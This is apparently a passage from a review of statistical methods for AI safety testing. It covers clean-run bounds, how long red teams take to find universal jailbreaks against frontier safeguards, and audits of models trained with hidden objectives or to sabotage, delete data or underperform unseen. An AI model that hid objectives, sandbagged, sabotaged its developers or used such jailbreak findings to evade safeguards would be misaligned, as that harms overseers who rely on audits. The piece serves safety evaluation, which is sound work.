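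The paper makes two stronger claims that need qualifying. One is that when failures are fairly common, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 for a 1% rate and 520 prompts. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate a single failure also favors the better system, because the worse system should have failed about five times and the better one about three. Kaur mentions this reversal later, but someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that a clean run can cancel out a known failure. It can't if the failure is, say, working instructions for a weapon, because the output already proves the system can produce them.

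The other claim is that below some failure rate, no feasible test can certify safety. If testers can run 100,000 independent trials and want the odds to halve, the limit is about one in 72,000. This follows from the assumptions, but Kaur chose the 100,000, and a tester with more computing power could lower the limit. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has a failure rate below the limit, because nobody has measured those rates well.

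### What a failed attack is worth

The same reasoning works for a red team that adapts its attacks as it goes. Let *q*₁ be the chance that its procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An acceptable system can still fall to an attack much stronger than any it will face in use, so *q*₀ needn't be zero. If the procedure fails, the evidence in bits is

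κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|.

One bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur calls κ the discrimination of the procedure.

An auditor can't interpret a red team's failed attack from its success rate against unsafe systems alone. A team might advertise that it breaks 90% of unsafe systems. If it breaks only 10% of acceptable ones, one in ten unsafe systems would survive, compared with nine in ten acceptable ones. κ is then 3.17 bits, enough to lower the auditor's probability that a surviving system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence if unsafe systems fail 0.1% of trials and acceptable ones fail 0.05%. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable systems, κ is 0.58 bits, and the probability falls only from 50% to 40%. If it breaks 90% of both kinds, κ is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

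These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. If the real target behaves better because it detects the test, *q*₁ measured on the control is too high, and the failed attack is weaker evidence than κ implies. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

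Adding up several failed attacks is also risky. By Kaur's formula, five independent failed attacks by the good red team give 15.85 bits of evidence, or odds of 59,000 to one in the system's favor. Few people would accept those odds, and rightly so, because the formula assumes that every unsafe system has the same 90% chance of breaking in each attack. Suppose instead that the red team always breaks nine in ten unsafe systems and can never find the flaw in the tenth. Its first failure is still evidence of safety, but later failures add none, because it would fail against the tenth system every time. A different red team with different methods would add more.

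### What counts as one trial

All these formulas use the number of independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the previous reply, the probes aren't independent, so together they count as one trial in Kaur's sense. A second trial would mean starting again with another person or another random seed, without carrying anything over from the first.

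Fixed prompt sets have a milder version of the problem. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in clusters of *m*, and that the results of any two prompts in a cluster have correlation ρ. If each result has variance σ², the total for a cluster has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

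For independent prompts it would be *m*σ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The bound after a clean run would then be roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With clusters of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size drops to 153. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Under either method, a clean run is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if the prompts were independent.

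Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out harmful prompts and reported that it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users would want to know the rate per response, since they receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give it. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

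The 1,640 responses aren't independent trials either. According to Kaur, the card says one of the four prompts got a bad response about half the time, while most prompts apparently never did, so responses to the same prompt resemble each other. If the correlation between those responses were 0.5, the 1,640 responses would give about as much information as 547 independent ones. Anthropic did give exact counts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that included exact numbers of both failures and trials.

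The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, makes a related distinction in its report AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's February 2026 summary of the report, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating the same questions, such as the 25 scenarios on Gray Swan's tracker, mainly makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise.

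Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions in the test may be unrepresentative by chance. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in general. Its analysts recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. In data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method narrowed the intervals but required more assumptions. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions much more consistently on one than on the other. However, all three benchmarks measured ability. If a safety test records no failures, a mixed model has no variation to divide between these two sources, and the width of the interval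 depends largely on the mixed model's assumptions.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

The rule of three counts each response only as good or bad. A prompt that a model refused may have had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, and testers who could tell which would learn much more from a clean run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behavior, and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment.

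The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method therefore fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

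Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. If the score follows a straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds (from −6 to −4). The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The tester could make this forecast without seeing any harmful responses.

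To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most of the work, they computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of responses. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest ones.

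The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues say that relying on ten prompts makes the method sensitive to which prompts are in the test. They leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so a developer who uses the method gets a single number with no equivalent of the 95% bound.

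A single sentence is also a narrow measure of harmful help, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful help. Forecasts of when some prompt would produce that keyword in more than half of its responses were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. They also checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because generating the billions of prompts of a real deployment would cost too much. Within those limits, a developer whose test found no failures can use the method to forecast whether failures will soon appear as the number of prompts grows, which the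 rule of three can't show.

The biggest practical obstacle is measuring small elicitation probabilities. The brute-force method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, more than three million per model. With one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five models, was 18%.

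With 10,000 responses per request, the grader's errors matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, nearly every request would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. The grader flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo, which is some reassurance. But it may make more errors on the other models' responses, and estimating a probability of one in ten thousand requires a grader that is wrong much less often than that.

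Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand. However, the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, a short run will probably miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. Outside testers of closed models usually can't use the method because it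 requires access to the model's internals.

The team also found that innocuous rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude. Because a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another, they, like Jones and colleagues, extrapolate from many requests to unseen ones.

### Official guidance, and when to stop testing

Official guidance covers little of this so far. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft includes a section on analyzing and reporting results, and comments closed on March 31. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Automated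 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators. It recommends power analysis for judging whether a benchmark has enough questions, but it excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help an auditor interpret a test in which no attacks succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on the opposite problem, that testers waste money on trials they don't need. Its free tool optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), can end a test early. It tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and some prior assumptions. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a target the user sets or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial settings, most with 2,000 planned runs, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores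 by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tool may stop before it sees a rare failure, because the interval narrows quickly after a string of identical results. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, "because a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". The tool therefore makes the interval five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. The lowest rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so this safeguard was never active in the tests that produced the reported savings. Pilditch validated the safeguard separately, but also warns that near 0% the intervals may contain the true rate less often than they should. In a simulation where the rate was not near 0%, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

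A simplified version of the stopping rule, which assumes independent trials and no prior preference for any failure rate, shows roughly how the settings affect a clean run. With Pilditch's target of 5 percentage points, testing would stop after about 70 trials without a failure, when the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 4% on the failure rate. The fivefold safeguard would extend the run to about 350 trials and lower the bound to 0.9%. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a tester would have to set the target to half a percentage point, and the run would take about 3,500 trials with the safeguard.

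## Attacker effort: how long or how costly it is to defeat a safeguard

A bound such as the rule of three assumes that harmful requests arrive at random, but a determined attacker keeps changing the attack until it works and then reuses it. Against such an attacker, a better measure of a safeguard is attacker effort, which is the time, money or skill needed for a first success.

Effort and success rate can change independently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same refusal rate could reflect very different amounts of attacker effort. If one of the successful attacks works on almost any request, an attacker might find it in an afternoon, but if each works on only a single narrow request, someone who needs help with a long project might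 search for months.

An effort figure also needs an estimand: the time a given kind of attacker, with given access and resources, would take to find an attack that meets a stated standard. Getting one rude reply out of a model is a very low standard. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) says the team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, because a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model.

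### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and anyone who gets a copy needs only the effort of reusing it. If a team spends 40 hours finding one and 1,000 people then spend ten minutes each using it, the average effort is about 12 minutes per person. The search time affects when the jailbreak first appears, and the reuse time affects how many people can use it afterwards.

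*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug bounty firm 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew on successive Anthropic models. By its own count, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Anthropic has clearly blocked many old jailbreaks, but an attacker needs only one that works, and the counts don't measure how long it would take to find a new one.

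OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests whether a known jailbreak still works after fixes. OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. Reusing that jailbreak no longer works on those tasks, but a new one may still be easy to find.

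### AISI's forty-fold difference

The best-known measurement of effort comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. On the second, the attack took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so AISI reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

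The 10 minutes largely reflect the time needed to reuse a public jailbreak, while the 7 hours reflect the time needed to find a new one. The comparison is fair for an attacker who uses the fastest method available that day, but it could change quickly. If someone had published the second jailbreak, defeating the second system might also have taken only minutes. If the first developer had blocked the public jailbreak, defeating its system would have taken as long as finding a new one. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore reflects how well the first developer kept up with public attacks.

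The 7-hour figure also applies to one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Davies says his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests, but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Across providers, he says, recent models took about 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI also found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Quoting 7 hours as the strength of a whole system would therefore greatly overstate its protection against most kinds of misuse.

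A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to how much companies invested in their defences.

### What a single break can establish

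AISI describes one search on each system, so the 40-fold ratio appears to rest on one jailbreak per system. It gives no uncertainty interval for the ratio. AISI normally repeated each task in its evaluations ten times, but a team can't repeat the discovery of a jailbreak it already knows.

The simplest way to find out how much that is worth is to assume a constant break rate, meaning that the team is as likely to succeed in the next hour as in any earlier one. If the mean time to a break is θ hours, the chance of finding nothing in *t* hours is

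e^(−*t*/θ).

This probability equals 5% when *t*/θ is about 3, so a *t*-hour search that finds nothing supports a mean of at least *t*/3 hours with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, applied to hours instead of prompts. For example, if a safeguard withstands 30 hours of expert attack, that is evidence for a mean of at least about 10 hours.

Finding one break also gives an upper limit on the mean time to a break, though a very loose one. If a search succeeds after *t* hours, the 95% interval for that mean is roughly *t*/3.7 to 39.5*t*. For a break after 7 hours, that is 1.9 to 277 hours.

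Now suppose that two systems are equally hard to break, with times *T*₁ and *T*₂. If time is measured in units of their common mean, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

P(*T*₂ ≥ *rT*₁) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/(1 + *r*).

With *r* = 39, the chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio times 39. For an observed ratio of 40, the interval is about 1.03 to 1,560, which only just excludes 1, the ratio if both systems were equally hard to break.

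AISI's conclusion that the second system is better protected is still credible, because its experts had to invent something to break it, and the two times don't capture that. But the 40-fold estimate shows little more than that the increase was large. Five independent breaks per system would narrow the interval to about 11 to 149, and sixteen would put it within a factor of about two either way. At 7 hours each, sixteen breaks of the stronger system would take 112 hours of expert work, which isn't much for a government institute or a large developer, but it would be harder to find sixteen capable teams that don't share what they know.

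A constant break rate is also only a convenient assumption. The rate rises if a team learns how the safeguard behaves as it works. It falls if the team tries its best ideas first and then runs out, in which case its later hours add little evidence.

### Six hours, and then a moving target

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault. The card contains no equivalent figure for the safeguards that users got.

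Comparing these six hours with the seven hours from 2025 can't show whether safeguards had stopped improving, because one test concerned cybersecurity and the other biology, and AISI's team had gained experience in between. The card also doesn't state how much AISI could see of the safeguards in this test. Even if all of these were equal, the interval for the ratio of 7 to 6, based on one break in each test, would run from about 0.03 to 45.

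OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 is much clearer about access. AISI had grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the system's internals. It could read the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, and AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

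Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. They used an interface that mirrored the product, and they too could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. This suggests that those attacks would be harder to reuse, but it doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one.

OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip), which would cost around a million dollars at an assumed price of one or two dollars an hour. That is the cost of the whole search, not the price of a single jailbreak. OpenAI ran several search techniques and kept searching after it had found something, so the first success may have come very early. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find a jailbreak.

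In September 2026, four private organisations again had grey-box access, this time to Astra, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required an attack to unlock prohibited behaviour while preserving the model's ability. OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and it put mitigations in place. Its internal testers had the advantage of being able to read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot do.

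The private teams' result would be more informative if OpenAI had published how many hours they spent. Finding nothing in 40 total hours of searching supports a mean time to success of at least 13 hours, while finding nothing in 4,000 hours supports a mean of at least 1,300. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated testing of Astra, but this counts only the computing used by the model under attack, so comparing it with the total for GPT-5.6 doesn't show which model was tested more. The card's account of jailbreak testing lists no round by AISI, so there is no Astra figure to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

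### Paying strangers to break in

A bounty programme can collect far more hours of attacks than one expert team. Anthropic used one to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs and are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic report that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. No participant met the condition for winning, which was to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

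The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated total of 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions. Four of them completed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

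Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible with later finding one in 3,700 hours, so the later result is not necessarily a setback. The first result supports a mean time to find a jailbreak of at least about 1,000 hours, and the second is consistent with any mean from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

The bounty hours also differ in kind from AISI's. In the first programme, participants averaged about 16 hours each, and the calculation treats 183 people working 16 hours each as equivalent to one person working about 3,000 hours. If an attack requires 40 hours of learning a particular system, most participants would have given up before reaching it, while a full-time expert might get there in a week. Participants also have a reason not to submit a jailbreak if a criminal group would pay more than $15,000 for it. A mean of 1,000 bounty hours therefore doesn't show that a system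 is 140 times harder to break than one that took AISI 7 hours.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which runs a lightweight check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic reports that this cut computation by a factor of 40 compared with its baseline classifier, and that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The lower bound on the mean time to find a universal jailbreak is then about 570 hours, which is below the prototype's 1,000 only because testers spent fewer hours on the new system.

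Anthropic was right to publish refusals and costs alongside hours of attacker effort, because a filter could resist attack indefinitely by blocking every request. Astra shows this trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing benign ones. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. A longer time to break a safeguard is clear evidence of improvement only if harmless users fare about as well as before.

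### What changes the number of hours

Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because it depends on the attacker's skill. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but nobody has measured how much longer. Experts also improve. Davies says his team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a team that takes 7 hours both this year and next may have faced a stronger safeguard the second time. Testers could correct for this by giving each new team both the old and new systems, in random order so that lessons from one don't always favor the same system.

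Insider access shortens the search for a way past a safeguard. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI also switched off certain mitigations and enforcement for the tests. Ordinary criminals would have none of this help and might lose accounts while they experimented, so AISI's hours may well underestimate how long they would need. This matters less when comparing systems, provided that testers have the same access to each, but developers decide how much access to give. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 before launch, although Anthropic had given government researchers early systems and internal security information in 2025.

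Automation is a more serious problem for a measure based on human time. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, an expert's hours become a small part of the effort. Testers would do better to report the computing cost, the number of queries and the human time needed to set up the search. The program should also be able to adapt to the defence, because adaptive attackers succeed far more often than the fixed attacks the defence's developers first tried. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) found the same pattern.

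Two breaks that took equally long may differ in what they give the attacker. Anthropic and partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK reports that it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. Reporting severity alongside hours would at least keep a quick but trivial break from counting as much as a quick and dangerous one. Estimating expected harm from those hours would also require assumptions about who is attacking and how often. These tests don't measure the effort or money needed to steal the model's weights, which would let an attacker avoid the developer's filters altogether.

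Finally, developers fix what testers find, so the first break may matter less than how quickly the fix arrives. Suppose that an attacker needs *f* days to find a jailbreak and the developer needs *p* days to notice and fix it. If the attacker starts a new search each time the old jailbreak stops working, they will have a working one for a fraction

*p* / (*p* + *f*)

of the time. With a one-day search and a three-day fix, that is 75%. The developer could get it down to about 3% by making the search take 100 days, or to 4% by fixing each jailbreak within an hour. An attacker who keeps spare jailbreaks in reserve would do better than the formula predicts. For an open-weight model, *p* has no limit, because the developer can't patch copies that other people run. The first jailbreak that works on such a copy will keep working, however long it took to find.

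## Measuring the quality of the red teaming itself

A red team may report few failures because the system is safe or because the testing was poor. Many automated tests use one model to attack another. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated tests of AI agents, reports that when the attacking model has to play a malicious user planning something catastrophic, existing tools either refuse the role or fail to get the target to do harmful work. The target then looks safer than it is.

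METR (2026) raised a similar doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, was. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Since the assessment missed these behaviours, it may have missed others like them.

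Three kinds of indicator describe the quality of a red-teaming exercise. Input indicators count what went into it, such as hours, people, access and budget. Coverage indicators describe the situations it tested. Detection power is the chance that it finds a flaw that exists. Inputs and coverage are easy to count, but an auditor needs to know the detection power to judge how strongly a failure to find flaws suggests that there are none.

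### Inputs and coverage

Outsiders have tried harder to grade access than any other input to red teaming. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts it into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. Minimal access to a company's internal test results means hearing the company's claims about what it found. Comprehensive access includes the full reports and the red-teaming transcripts, so an evaluator could discover a bad method or a misleading summary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to be independent of the company. Better inputs give a team more chances to find flaws, but two teams with the same hours and access may still differ greatly in what they find.

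Coverage has several dimensions, including the type of harm, the language, the length of the conversation and the tools an agent can use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes S-Eval, a test that divides harms into eight dimensions and more than 100 narrower risks. The review also cites JailBench, a set of Chinese prompts that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed. A red team that works only in English can therefore cover every type of harm and still miss much of what a multilingual service will face.

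Coverage percentages are easy to inflate when tests vary along several dimensions. Ten types of harm, five languages, three conversation lengths and four sets of tools make 600 combinations. Ten well-chosen tests can include every harm, language, length and tool set at least once, so a team could truthfully claim 100% coverage of each dimension after trying 1.7% of the combinations. The team doesn't need to test all 600, but its report should at least show which ones it tried.

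Even when red teaming covers a category of behaviour, it may test very few situations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits of four behaviours that could weaken human control over a model, using 16 scenarios in all and 20 repetitions. One model's rate of 0.3 for unauthorised persistence came entirely from a single scenario. As with attack success rates, the average alone doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many.

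### Finding flaws that someone planted

The most direct way to measure detection power is to run the same procedure on a positive control. One group trains a model to have a known flaw, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tests the model as it would any other. The detection rate is the share of such tests that find the flaw. In Kaur's formula for the worth of a failed attack, this rate is *q*₁.

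Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and had four teams of people look for it. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for a success rate of three out of four is 19% to 99%, and all four teams looked for the same flaw in the same model. Repeating the experiment with those teams would be pointless because they now know the answer.

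AI agents can play the game repeatedly because each run starts without memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) found the same hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. If "many" means more than four, either the agents kept making the same mistakes or some correct findings were lost when Anthropic combined them. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability.

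A second Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced to get that result.

AuditBench is a much larger set of positive controls. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version always flatters the user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checked whether any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

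With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Other tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following them up.

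These averages combine detection rates that vary widely between flaws. The chat-only agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, raised the count for deference to 41 but lowered the count for animal welfare to 37. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them.

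Detection depends just as much on how the flaw was trained into the model. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Across all the tools, average detection was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A developer could therefore report a high detection rate by choosing a test model whose flaw is easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which of them best resembles a future model whose flaw arose unintentionally. They add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves.

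The scoring is also generous. An agent that must always make ten guesses will make at least nine wrong ones in most runs, and a real auditor would still have to pick out the right one. Even if she always could, and started by assuming a 50% chance that a model had such a flaw, a failed search at a detection rate of 35.5% would lower that probability only to 39%.

A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a red team that calls every model dangerous will catch every dangerous model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) measured both. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the same settings used before a real release. Samuel Bowman, who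 plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models.

He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by coin toss one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. The result is encouraging, but three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. In another experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), testers who had only black-box access, and so could not see a model's internals, could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

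Without Bowman, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but its overall report left this out. Those two models' average scores also looked no worse than those of the harmless models, so a developer who published only the averages would have reported both as ordinary models. Bowman caught them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

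### Estimating what both teams missed

A detection rate for planted flaws doesn't show how many real flaws remain in the system under test. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates that number from the overlap between two independent searches.

Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The first team finds *n*₁ of them, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If the second team is no more likely to find a flaw that the first team found than any other, its share of the first team's flaws should be about the same as its share of all flaws:

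*m*/*n*₁ ≈ *n*₂/*N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

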